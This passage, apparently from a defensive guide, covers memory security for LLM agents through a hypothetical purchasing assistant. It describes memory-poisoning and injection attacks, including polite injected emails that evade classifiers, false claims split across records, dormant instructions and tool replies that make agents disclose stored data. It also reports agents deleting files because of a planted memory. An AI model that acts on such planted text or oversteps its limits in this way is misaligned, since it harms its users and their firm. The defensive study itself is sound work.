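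Extraction can also lose a record's owner. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a bug in one memory system. In its example, Alice writes that she is meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge, and a background step extracts the fact. That step ran without a user attached, so it left the owner field blank, and the system treated records with a blank owner as shared content that everyone could read. The developers fixed the bug before it affected any outside user, with one line of code that copied the owner from the original message. The same fault could appear wherever a background job creates records, and a correct search filter wouldn't catch it because the record's owner field is wrong.

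*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports a third case, in which the memory software AgentMemory failed a benchmark test of isolation between users. A later issue report identified a missing filter in the software's shared search path. None of the three cases is a confirmed leak from one client company to another, but all had ordinary causes: a field left blank, a check on the wrong level of identity, and an overlooked search path.

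### Extracting records through ordinary requests

If users' memories are not separated, an ordinary user can collect other people's records by asking the agent for them. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* on an agent that queried health records and one that shopped online. Each agent kept 200 past requests in a shared memory and added those most similar to a new request to the model's input as examples. Thirty prompts asking for these examples extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 of 200 from the shopping agent. In a purchasing assistant, past requests would contain suppliers, quantities and prices.

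A strict scope for each user would block this attack, but records can still leak in other ways. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack through a tool that the agent uses. Text in the tool's replies leads the agent to keep searching the current user's memory and reveal what it finds. The attack recovered 80.0% of the records with unlimited triggers and 47.0% with 20. It needs no access across users, because the attacker collects from each user in turn. If Company A and Company B use the same price-comparison tool, its operator could still learn about both, even though their accounts are separate.

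### Sharing that somebody has authorised

Some memory is useful only if people share it. AWS accepts shared namespaces that a team has designed and authorised, but considers sharing by default a failure to prevent. Its examples are a product knowledge base that every support agent reads and a working context for one team. Each has its own named namespace, and each agent's role lists the shared namespaces it may reach. Someone at the firm therefore has to decide that Company A's laboratory team will share a memory, and an auditor can find that decision in the configuration.

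Company A's purchasing rules are the simplest case, since every employee's assistant needs them and no assistant should change them. They may not belong in memory. Microsoft recommends memory for what an agent learns from its interactions, and a separate knowledge base for content an organisation has written and approved.

Daly divides memory into four levels: rules for the whole platform, which agents can never change; knowledge shared within one client; one user's preferences; and temporary notes for a session. Daly's team first gave each client a single configuration for all its users. When people needed exceptions, they could only change the setting for everyone or work around it. The team then let a user's record override specific fields while the client's configuration stayed authoritative. The purchasing assistant would need the same arrangement, with a list of the fields that Ruth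 may override. The list could include her preferred currency but should not include the 500-euro threshold for a second quote.

Team memory is harder because members both write it and rely on it. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a design in which colleagues share a saved workspace with task settings, tool configurations and finished output, but no conversations. Owners control the workspace, stewards may edit it, and viewers may use it with their own data without changing the original. This would let Ruth share her method for comparing glove suppliers with her colleague Priya without sharing her chats about her budget.

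Personal and team records can also disagree. If the laboratory decides to stop buying from Carrow, Ruth's older preference will still closely match her request for gloves, so choosing records by similarity alone would not favour the team's decision. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) tracks whether each record is still valid under the team's current consensus and uses that, along with relevance, to choose records.

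### Conversations with several people in them

Giving each user a separate memory scope is not precise enough once several people join a conversation. Suppose Ruth privately tells the assistant that she can spend 9,000 euros on a centrifuge. Later she adds Carrow's account manager to the conversation and asks for a quote. Because Ruth is the user making the request, a search of her scope may return her budget, which the assistant could then reveal to the seller.

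Liu proposes a rule based on who was present when the assistant saved a record. The software may use record *F* in conversation *C* only if

V(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*),

where V(*C*) is the set of people who can see the conversation now and Aud(*F*) is the set who were there when the assistant learned the fact. The account manager is in V(*C*) but not in the audience for the budget, so the budget stays out. A delivery date that all of them discussed remains available when Ruth is alone, since Ruth by herself is a subset of the group. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes everybody is and uses only public records.

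In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the model's input, and the software fell back to public records in all 16 cases that required it. Liu explains that the rule excludes forbidden facts by construction because it is a fixed check on set membership. The test therefore shows that the software follows the rule on invented data. It did not involve real attackers, and it assumed that the channel's list of participants was correct.

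The rule fits badly with teams whose members change. If Lena joins the laboratory team in June, every earlier team record has an audience without Lena, so none of them can appear in a conversation she is part of. Liu accepts this overblocking for the sake of safety. *Collaborative Memory*, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, handles changing teams better because it bases access on permissions. It keeps private and shared records in separate tiers and logs where each came from. It decides what a reader sees using a graph of who may use which agents and which resources those agents may open. When the firm adds Lena to the graph, she gains access to the records her permissions cover. As Liu notes, this design relies on the permission graph being correct, so someone who has left the team would keep their access if their entry were out of date.

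Summaries are a problem under either system because a sentence can combine facts from several conversations. Those facts may have different permitted audiences, and they can't be checked separately once combined. Liu's system withholds such summaries from everyone except the assistant's owner. For the purchasing assistant, it is safest to consolidate records only with others from the same scope.

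### When one person's habit becomes everyone's rule

Authorised sharing can go wrong without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 34 conventions that each made sense for one user and saved them in memory shared by all users. In one case, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. A later user who means the calendar year gets a count for the past 12 months, with no sign that the definition has changed.

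The researchers paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, had completed correctly without it. They ran each pair three times and counted how often the convention changed the result. They then repeated the test after adding a model that rewrote each interaction to remove personal conventions before it was stored.

| Shared memory | Later runs changed | Later runs changed after rewriting |
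|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III database | 60% | 41% |
| Health records, eICU database | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates don't estimate how often this happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers wrote the conventions to cause errors and chose related later tasks. The rows are more useful for comparing the agents. The Slack agent stored conversation, and deleting the sentence with the convention removed nearly all the effect. The health agent also stored the code it had written, and rewriting the text didn't change that code. For example, a rule that rounded costs to whole numbers remained as a rounding function, which the agent copied into its next query.

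The errors are also easy to miss, since 98% of the failures on the eICU database were wrong answers and only 2% were missing ones. For example, Ruth might ask the purchasing assistant to compare prices without delivery because her laboratory collects its own orders. If that comparison becomes a shared procedure, Priya's comparisons would leave out delivery costs too, and the assistant might show her the wrong supplier as the cheapest. Stored procedures need a closer review than stored facts before a team shares them, because the convention may be in a step that nobody described in words.

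Restricting shared memory can make it less useful. *GateMem* (2026) tests shared-memory agents in 91 long episodes with several people, checking at 2,218 points whether the agents help authorised users, refuse others and stop using deleted information. It found a consistent tension among these three goals across the memory systems and models tested.

### Memory passed from one agent to another

Company A might add an approvals agent that reviews orders before the assistant sends them. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), multi-agent frameworks usually either share all memory, which leaks private information, or share none, which stops agents from learning from each other. It suggests a middle course in which a project manager's agent sees a developer's summaries but not the code behind them. The approvals agent could likewise receive the order, the price and the list of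 suppliers the assistant asked for quotes, but not Ruth's preferences or past conversations.

Keeping most of the assistant's memory away from the approvals agent also makes the agent's check more independent. Habler, the Cisco researcher, told Help Net Security that an agent reading another's memory inherits any hidden faults or malicious content in it, and recommended scanning data as it passes between agents. Suppose text on Velden's web page has caused the assistant to store a false note that Velden is an approved supplier. If the approvals agent reads that note, it will approve the order because of it. If it checks Company A's supplier list instead, it will find no entry for Velden and can stop the order.

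## Deciding what may be written to memory

An approvals agent with its own supplier list can stop one order to Velden, but the false note stays in memory and affects the next request. Software can also refuse the note when the assistant tries to save it. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* recommends checking before each write whether the caller may write, whether the user intended the write, where the content came from, and whether the platform should keep that kind of data.

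Checking the caller would not stop Velden, because the assistant opens Velden's page in Ruth's own session, with her token, and writes to her own store. A check on intent would reject the note, because Ruth asked for a price comparison and said nothing about approved suppliers. A check on origin would also reject it, provided the software knows that the claim came from a web page. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* defines write authorisation as requiring an authenticated source for every record and a check that approves that source for that particular write before consolidation. Under this definition, the source of the note is Velden's website, even though the assistant saved it in Ruth's session.

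### Which kinds of data to allow

Microsoft offers three classes of data as an example of a policy.

| Class | Microsoft's examples | Rule | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Passwords, API keys, payment data, government IDs, known malicious patterns | Never save | The number of the laboratory's payment card |
| Never inferred | Health, race, religion, politics | Save only if the user states it | A latex allergy |
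| General | Preferences, tasks, context | Save with standard safeguards | Tuesday deliveries |

The middle class is the hardest to apply, because the platforms are designed to infer things about users. If Ruth always orders nitrile gloves and once returned a box of latex ones, a model could write that she has a latex allergy, which is health data she never gave. AWS's default prompt allows such inferences, so the firm would have to add an exception for sensitive subjects, and the model might not always follow it. But if Ruth says "I'm allergic to latex, so only show me nitrile", Microsoft's rule lets the platform save the allergy.

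Software can enforce the blocked class more reliably because many of these items have a fixed form. A card number includes a check digit, for example, so a scanner can rule out most order numbers of the same length. Scanners still raise some false alarms. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops, on 124,462 rounds of test conversations. The Aegis scanner refused 109 (0.09%) as suspected leaks of login details because people discussing software set-up had typed strings that looked like passwords.

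These classes protect Ruth's privacy better than they protect Company A's money. "Velden is the approved glove supplier" counts as general data because it is neither a password nor a sensitive personal fact. The firm also needs a rule that the purchasing assistant must take approved suppliers, spending limits and payment details from Company A's purchasing system and may not keep a separate version in memory.

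### Labelling where a record came from

Microsoft asks for every record to be labelled with its source, the identity behind the write, the time and the model version. A firm could use the model version to find every record that a faulty extraction model had written.

A source label identifies the channel through which content arrived, not whether the content is true. Aegis treats users' messages as internal, and tool results, web pages and notes from other agents as untrusted. Carrow's correct price list would be untrusted, while a price that Ruth misremembered would be internal. A caller may give a record a lower trust level than the caller's own, but never a higher one.

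When a model rewrites text, it can drop the label or strengthen the claim. The survey describes an experiment in which stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. It also lists ways an outside claim can gain authority, such as passing through the agent's own summary or being repeated by a trusted tool. Suppose the assistant reads Velden's page and writes "glove supplier: Velden (approved)" in its session summary. If a later process extracts facts from that summary and labels them by their immediate source, the claim will appear to come from the assistant.

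*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of instructing the model that writes memories. One asks for helpful memories and ignores how far to trust each source. The other adds readable cues about the source, but the platform's own metadata remains authoritative. The metadata should override the cues because Velden's page could contain the words "source: Company A purchasing department", which a model might copy into the record. The software should set the label based on the channel the content came through. If it merges several records, the merged record should take the label of the least trusted one.

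### What the available controls stop and miss

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile fields | Text that fits no field, such as an order to forward invoices | A false value in a valid field, such as Velden as preferred supplier | Useful facts that have no field |
| Extraction instructions, such as reading only the user's messages | Many claims from web pages and emails | Text that a link or a paste puts in the user's message, and lapses by the model | Useful facts that tools found |
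| Injection classifier | Text worded as a command to the model | False statements in ordinary prose | Extra processing and some false alarms |
| Comparing the write with the user's request | Saving that the task did not call for | False content in a record the user did ask for | An extra check, and the loss of some helpful notes |
| User confirmation | Records that the user recognises as wrong | Claims the user can't judge or approves unread | The user's attention |
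| Quarantine | Any effect while the record waits for review | Records that raise no suspicion | Reviewers' time, and delay for genuine records |
| Read-only store | Every write by the agent to that store | Harm within the session, and writes by other routes | Nothing new learned in that store |

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, combines two of these methods. According to Microsoft, classifiers strip malicious text from content before the assistant saves it, and a feature called Task Adherence checks whether an explicit memory write matches what the user wanted. Microsoft gives no detection rates for either. It mentions Task Adherence only for explicit writes, so the feature may not cover memories that a background process infers from a conversation.

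Read-only access is the strongest control in the table because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic recommends it for any store the agent doesn't need to change. But the firm sets access when it creates the session, before it knows whether Ruth's request will lead to a supplier's website. The firm could split the work between two sessions. One would browse with no writable store and return only product, supplier and price, while the other would talk to Ruth and keep her preferences. Velden could still give a false price, but the returned data would have no field where it could claim to be approved.

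### False statements that look ordinary

Karunanidhi's main test shows the limit of classifiers. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, such as that the user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. Adding these 360 records, about 1.2% of the memory, reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

Aegis screens every write in up to four stages: a check of length and structure, a scan for secrets, rules for injection phrases and, for riskier content, a language model. It caught 83% of a standard set of indirect injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless sentences containing typical trigger words, but it refused none of the 360 false records. Karunanidhi argues that a better classifier wouldn't help, because the text of a false record contains no command to detect. To find out that a record is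 false, software has to check it against another source, such as Company A's supplier list for a claim about an approved supplier.

*MemPoison* compares a wider range of defences on 1,227 hand-checked cases and ten models. The simplest attacks plant one false record. Others split a false claim into several harmless-looking ones, or plant an instruction that takes effect only in a certain situation. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker wanted.

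| Defence | One false record | Split across records | Dormant instruction | All attacks | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% | 94.4% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% | 94.0% |
| Injection classifier (PromptGuard) | 13% | 30% | 35% | 28% | 93.3% |
| Check against existing records | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% | 93.7% |
| A model that judges each write | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 93.8% |
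| Several defences combined, including one at retrieval | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 93.8% |

Checking new memories against existing records works best on a single false claim, which usually contradicts one of those records. It works much less well when the claim is split across several memories. Ruth's assistant might save on different days that Company A has two glove suppliers, that the newer one delivers faster, and that the newer one is Velden. No single statement looks dangerous, and the assistant combines them only when it retrieves all three. The check would also flag true updates, such as Ruth's news that deliveries have moved to Thursdays.

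A badly chosen filter can do more harm than good. One filter rejected text that a language model scored as statistically unlikely. With it in place, the share of correct answers fell from 94.4% to 61.3%, and attacks still succeeded in 59% of cases.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested defences only on harmless traffic, running each one three times on 750 turns of long conversations. A filter with eight patterns for typical injection phrases never fired. A model that judged each turn before storage blocked the same three turns in every run, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and raised the use of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) by 1.5%. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a drop of a few points. In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection that Bhowmik cites, another detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on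 harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### A gate tested on a simulated office

In July 2026, Torres and colleagues published a defence for the office assistant whose memory they had poisoned through emails and calendar invitations. Their attacker can send the user messages but can't access the agent or its memory store. The assistant processes each message on arrival, and its memory design determines what it saves. The researchers adapted five existing designs (A-Mem, Mem0, MemoryOS, Letta and ExpeL) and ran each on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every agent processed 32 emails and invitations from an invented week, some of which changed earlier ones, and then received a planted message. The researchers repeated each scenario five times.

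The researchers wrote each planted message in two styles. The blunt version orders the agent to copy an outside address on all client mail. The polite version introduces the address's owner as a new colleague who handles records and asks the reader to include her. A ChatGPT model told to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the blunt messages and 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter, a model trained for this job, caught none of either. The results for the researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, are for the polite version.

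AM-Sentry places a model in front of the store as a judge, under one of three policies. The loosest asks only whether the record will be useful later. The next has the judge give four scores between 0 and 1, which go into two formulas:

U = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

V = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves the record if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user's own statement and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

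If the judge follows this guide, an instruction in an untrusted email has V = 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. A false change of address counts as contact information, so V is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the judge considers the address essential for future tasks, U is 0.6 even if the sender is untrusted, and the software saves the record. A false fact has V = 0 whoever sent it, so the claim that Velden is an approved supplier would also pass.

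The strictest policy has seven checks. One assesses whether the content could cause harm, for example by redirecting messages, and the policy refuses any record that scores poorly on it, whatever type of information the record contains. Records that pass go to a second judge, which looks for signs that planted text misled the first.

| Policy | Share of planted messages that the agents saved |
|---|---|
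| None | About 98% |
| A-MAC, an existing filter that considers only usefulness | 84% on average |
| Usefulness question | About 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with DeepSeek |
| Four scores | 70% to 84% with Gemini, and 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini |
| Seven checks | 15% on average, but 77% with Llama |

Torres and colleagues then added a second screen that examines records when the agent retrieves them. The share of attacks that got past both the seven checks and this screen and changed the agent's behaviour averaged under 12%, or 20% with Llama.

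Questions and tasks about the same invented week tested whether stricter policies made the agent perform worse. They covered both facts that had changed and facts that had not. With A-Mem, the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the stricter settings, and the agent chose tools about as accurately as before. Performance fell more with Llama because it rejected many legitimate records. ExpeL, which stores past action plans, also tended to do worse as the policy became stricter.

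The gain in security is large, but it may shrink outside the test. The researchers chose the weights by intuition, and their attackers didn't know about the defence or adapt to it. An attacker can also try more than once. If each message had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten messages would succeed about 72% of the time. The test's invented week of 32 events may also contain few of the unusual details that a strict judge would wrongly refuse.

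### Forcepoint's proposal for scoring risk

A firm could use fixed rules instead of a model to judge what may be written to memory. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes such a system for the security company Forcepoint. The software adds points for warning signs, then rejects a risky record, quarantines it, marks it as untrusted or asks the user to confirm it. A phrase such as "from now on" adds 30 points, as does a contact or supplier the organisation has never dealt with. A conflict with an existing record adds 40, and a change to a sensitive category, such as payment instructions or supplier information, adds 20. The source's reputation also counts, but Faizan does not specify how many points it adds.

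The rules are easy to explain, but they can't distinguish an attack from a genuine change of mind. A web page stating that Velden is Company A's glove supplier would score 90: 30 for the new supplier, 40 for the conflict with Carrow and 20 for the category. If Ruth decided to switch and typed "From now on, order my gloves from Velden", her message would score 120, because it also contains the suspicious phrase. Only the source distinguishes the two cases, so its weight matters most. Sunil and colleagues found in January 2026 that trust-score thresholds are hard to set.

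Forcepoint's only published test is a short Python simulation with one web page and one question. Faizan calls it a concept, not production code. It uses different rules from the proposal and scores records when the agent retrieves them, so it doesn't test a check on what is written to memory. In the simulation, every unconfirmed record starts with 25 points, and words such as "vendor" or "support" add 25. The agent refuses to use any record with 50 or more, so it would reject an unconfirmed record such as "Carrow is my usual glove vendor".

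### Why most alarms would be false

Hostile records are rare, so even a good detector mostly flags harmless ones. In an invented example, the purchasing assistant produces 10,000 candidate records a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector catches 90% of hostile records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It catches 9 hostile records, misses 1 and raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,990), so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

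The next table varies the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Bhowmik measured the 0.4% false-alarm rate, and the 6% is the ChatGPT model's detection rate for polite messages. The two figures come from different detectors, so the last row is only an illustration.

| Hostile records detected | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
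| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| 6% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 40 | 1.5% |

Source labels can improve these odds. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 candidates contain text from outside Company A, and all 10 hostile records are among them. If the first detector checks only those 500, it still catches 9 attacks but raises only about 5 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms are real. The firm would have to treat messages prefilled by a link as outside text, because otherwise they would count as Ruth's own.

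### When to ask the user

If 2,500 employees used the assistant, each would create four candidate records a day. Asking them to confirm every record would produce 10,000 prompts a day for 10 attacks, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading. Asking only about the 109 records that the first detector flags would give each employee a tolerable one prompt roughly every 23 days, but eleven in twelve prompts would concern harmless records, which still teaches people to approve. None of the tests described above measured how users respond to such prompts.

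The confirmation prompt should also show the user what would be saved and where it came from. "Velden's website describes Velden as Company A's approved glove supplier. Save this?" gives Ruth that information, while "Save this preference?" does not. The survey describes one system that asks people to confirm an exact value for a particular tool. Under such a rule, Ruth's approval of Velden for a price search would not extend to placing orders.

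Some records need a reviewer other than the user. Ruth can confirm her own delivery day, but she may not know which suppliers Company A has approved, and a confidently worded record could persuade her. The purchasing department should review those records or, better, the software should check them against the department's supplier list. Background extraction often finishes after Ruth has closed the window, so the software can quarantine a record and ask her about it at the start of the next session, when she may still remember the conversation.

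### Whether strict gating removes the benefit of memory

Memory is useful partly because nobody has to decide what to save. Ruth would not fill in a form to record that she prefers quotes in euros. If the software saves only what she explicitly confirms, she will have to repeat such details. An assistant that refuses outside material also can't remember a supplier's genuine quote. In one of Karunanidhi's tests, which involved no attack, the correct facts had arrived through an untrusted channel, and a strong penalty on such records at retrieval cut accuracy from 86% to 4%.

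The measured losses from gates on writing are much smaller. The better defences in *MemPoison* reduced correct answers by about one percentage point, and AM-Sentry caused little loss with capable models. These tests probably understate the loss, because most of their questions are about facts that a test designer thought worth remembering. Xiong and colleagues found that saving everything also does harm, so refusing some records can improve an agent's work even if nobody is attacking it.

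A firm can also apply strict rules only where a false record would do damage. In *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, Salesforce engineers Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan call deciding what to retain the hardest part of building memory, because keeping too much creates noise and keeping too little limits the memory's use. Their software decides whether to add, update, delete or disregard each candidate memory, and records its type, time, source and confidence. It gives trusted business records priority over remarks in conversation. They report no measurements. For the purchasing assistant, a similar design could save Ruth's currency and delivery day without asking, hold a new supplier for review, and never take a spending limit from a conversation.

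The firm can test whether its gate is too strict. The survey recommends reporting how many legitimate writes the system accepts, separately from how many attacks it stops. It also recommends setting a minimum score for useful work before testing begins, higher than the agent's score with memory switched off. If Ruth's assistant can't beat that minimum once the gate is on, Company A is paying for memory that doesn't help her enough.

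## Checking memory when the agent reads it

A write gate checks a record once, but the assistant may keep reading that record for months, and the record can become unsafe to use in that time. Ruth's note about Tuesday deliveries became wrong when deliveries moved to Thursday, and an intruder may have edited a record after the gate accepted it. A record can also be accurate and unaltered but belong to a different task. Last year's supplier list would help Ruth answer an auditor's question about an old order, but the assistant shouldn't use it to choose a supplier today. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* makes this distinction between records that are relevant to a request and records that are eligible to guide it.

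Microsoft's advice to treat memory as candidate context means that a search only finds candidates, and something else must decide whether the assistant may use them. The model is a poor choice for that job. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents that could delete files and had a record in memory asking them to do so. A casually worded record that gave a reason but claimed no authority was enough to get all ten models to delete files.

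Telling the model where a record came from doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, memories stated their source in readable text, but no software enforced it. The attacker's action still went ahead in 97% or 100% of invented cases, depending on which small model had written the memories. Ordinary code should therefore make as many of these checks as possible.

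### Scope and age

Before a record reaches the model, the scope check compares the record's owner with the user in the current login token, in case the search filter let through someone else's record, as MemClaw's did.

Google Cloud lets developers set a time limit after which Memory Bank deletes a record. A 30-day limit might suit a quoted price, but it would make Ruth repeat her preference for euros every month. A record that somebody replaced yesterday would also remain until its time limit expired.

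Many memory systems keep a replaced record and mark it as no longer valid, so auditors can still find it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether that mark stops the agent from receiving the record. They gave five systems an old company policy and its replacement, then asked agents to make a decision that the policy governed, such as whether to approve a software release. Two systems, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with one setting changed, returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one. They tried several remedies on these two systems, using nine models.

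| Remedy | Trials in which the agent took the prohibited action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against the current policy | 18.1% |
| Leaving records marked invalid out of the search | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the agent received only the text of the two policies and couldn't tell which one was current. The check on the chosen action had an unrealistic advantage, since the researchers gave it the text of the old policy.

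The search filter works only if something has marked the old record as outdated. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both the old and new policies and marked none of the nine old ones. Graphiti marked four and Zep marked six, but Zep doesn't show the mark to applications. AWS also marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so the software firm should test whether its own searches leave them out.

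If there is no mark, software can look for records that contradict each other and withhold the older one, but it needs reliable dates. An early version of a tool by Shen and colleagues guessed the age of records from the order of the search results. On a store without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of prohibited actions from 0% to 100%. The revised tool keeps both records and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older.

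### Signatures that reveal tampering

An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) is a short code that software computes from a text and a secret key. If one character of the text changes, the code changes too, and nobody can compute the right code without the key. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, applies this to memory. When the platform saves a record, it computes

tag = HMAC_*K*(content ‖ session ID ‖ timestamp),

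where *K* is the secret key and ‖ joins the fields together, and it stores the tag beside the record. When the assistant retrieves the record, the software computes the tag again from the stored fields and compares the two. If an intruder with access to the database has changed "Carrow" to "Velden", the tags differ and the software discards the record. A record that the intruder inserted has no valid tag.

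AWS recommends this method for sensitive records, with its key management service producing the codes. AgentCore Memory's history keeps the changes made by consolidation, but it doesn't show whether somebody edited a record outside that process.

The tag protects only the fields used to compute it. Sharma's formula omits the user ID and the origin label, so an intruder could relabel a website's claim as Ruth's own statement and the tag would still match. The firm should include the scope, the origin and any expiry date in the tag's input. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a signed record with an origin label, retrieval rules and an expiry date. The firm should also plan for key replacement, which invalidates every earlier record in Sharma's design.

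Sharma tested the method on 15 questions about company policy. Records planted directly in the database changed the agent's answer in 93% to 100% of cases without the signature check and in none with it. But when a legitimate user planted a false record through normal use, the platform signed it, and the attack still succeeded in at least 93% of cases. Passing the check shows only that nobody has altered the record since the platform signed it, not that its content is true.

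Leong found a similar limit. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, as fixed checks should if the code is correct. In another test, a party with valid permission for certain files got the agent to delete files covered by that permission in 31 of 42 trials.

Sharma adds a majority vote to limit the effect of false records with valid signatures. The software retrieves 20 signed records and answers the question five times, each time using five records drawn at random from the 20. A single planted record appears in a quarter of the draws, so it seldom affects a majority of the answers. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. With three planted records, Sharma's calculated worst-case success rate rises from 10.4% to 68.4%. The method also multiplies the number of model calls, which would be expensive for every glove order.

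### Screening the text again

Microsoft recommends scanning retrieved records for malicious content with its Prompt Shields classifier before they reach the model, and warns that such checks slow retrieval. Google suggests its own scanner, Model Armor. A second scan can catch records that bypassed the write gate or that an older detector missed. Like a scan at the gate, it misses false statements in ordinary prose.

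In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) used a model to score each record from 0 to 100 for malice, and varied the score at which the software blocked it to measure how much a stricter setting would help. The strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of attacks. A much stricter setting let through only 3.7% of attacks, but also only a third of legitimate actions. The only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

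Software can also check the selected records together, which matters when an attacker splits a claim about Velden across three notes that each look harmless. The survey describes a system that checks pairs of records against rules someone must write in advance, and reports any pairs that conflict.

### Letting a record's origin limit the tools it can trigger

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and stores its details. On Tuesday the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If an attacker wrote the bank account number on that invoice, the agent can follow the right steps and still pay the wrong person. The attack needs no hidden instruction, so a scanner that looks for one would not detect it.

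Information-flow control deals with this by attaching a trust label to every value and carrying the label along as the value moves. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the lower trust of the two. With trust *I* on a simple numerical scale, the rules are:

*I*(result) = min(*I*(a), *I*(b))

The tool may run only if *I*(inputs) ≥ *I*_min(tool).

If text from a web page has trust 0 and Ruth's own statements have trust 2, a summary that combines the page with Ruth's message has trust 0. If the payment tool requires trust 2, the software refuses to pay an account number taken from that summary, however convincing it looks. A second label, for confidentiality, makes a result as secret as its most secret input. This could stop the assistant from putting Carrow's negotiated price in an email to Velden.

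Signatures can't replace these labels, because the platform signs whatever the assistant writes, including a summary of a hostile page. Ouyang and Hou (2026) found in *MemLineage* that a defence relying on signatures alone failed in this situation. Their system also tracks which earlier records influenced each new one, and refuses sensitive actions if that history leads back to an outside source. In six banking tests with a deliberately vulnerable set-up, attacks succeeded every time against signatures alone and never against the full system. But the system has to estimate how strongly one record influenced the next, and the link to the outside source can weaken over several rewrites.

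Louck's design avoids that estimate by using the channel label set when each record was saved. Rewriting a record cannot raise its label. Values from the user or an approved tool may trigger actions, the agent's own notes may only inform answers, and outside text has no authority. An untrusted value can gain authority if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a bank, confirm it, or if the user approves that particular action.

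*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* uses similar rules, with stricter requirements for riskier actions.

| Action | Lowest level of trust required | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Outside text | Looking up Velden's prices |
| Navigation | The user's own history | Returning to a supplier site that Ruth has used |
| Purchases, changes to passwords, other outside effects | A confirmation that the platform recorded | Ordering gloves |

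This gate depends on accurate labels. When the researchers removed 20% of the source labels, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

### What origin limits cost

Louck compared the design with other defences on eight models. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 68% of attacks that disguised where the text came from, for example by having the agent summarise it. Louck's versions of existing information-flow systems did no better, because they protect a single session and assume that stored memory is clean. Under the new design, no attack succeeded, and all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed went ahead. The check took about a millionth of a second, compared with two seconds for a call to a model that judges the record.

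Labels reduced task completion much more in a broader test. Girrens and Wang split 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into several requests each, so that later steps needed stored results. Their agent wrote its whole plan before opening any outside text and saw only descriptions of earlier results. Labels cut the share of tasks it completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because the software rejected plans that fed outside information into a protected tool. They lowered the attack success rate only from 0.3% to 0.2% of runs, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all attacks. The researchers consider their attack a weak test of delayed poisoning, so labels may protect more than that difference suggests.

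The gap between the two studies probably comes from differences in their legitimate tasks. In Louck's main test, trusted sources could confirm the outside information. When Louck removed that option in a related test, completed tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Girrens and Wang's test had no such option, although they suggest adding one, along with labels for individual fields. A genuine Carrow invoice arrives by the same route as a forged one, so an agent that can't check the account number elsewhere has to refuse both. Company A could avoid much of this loss of legitimate work by letting the assistant look up payees in the company's purchasing system.

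### Approval before the action

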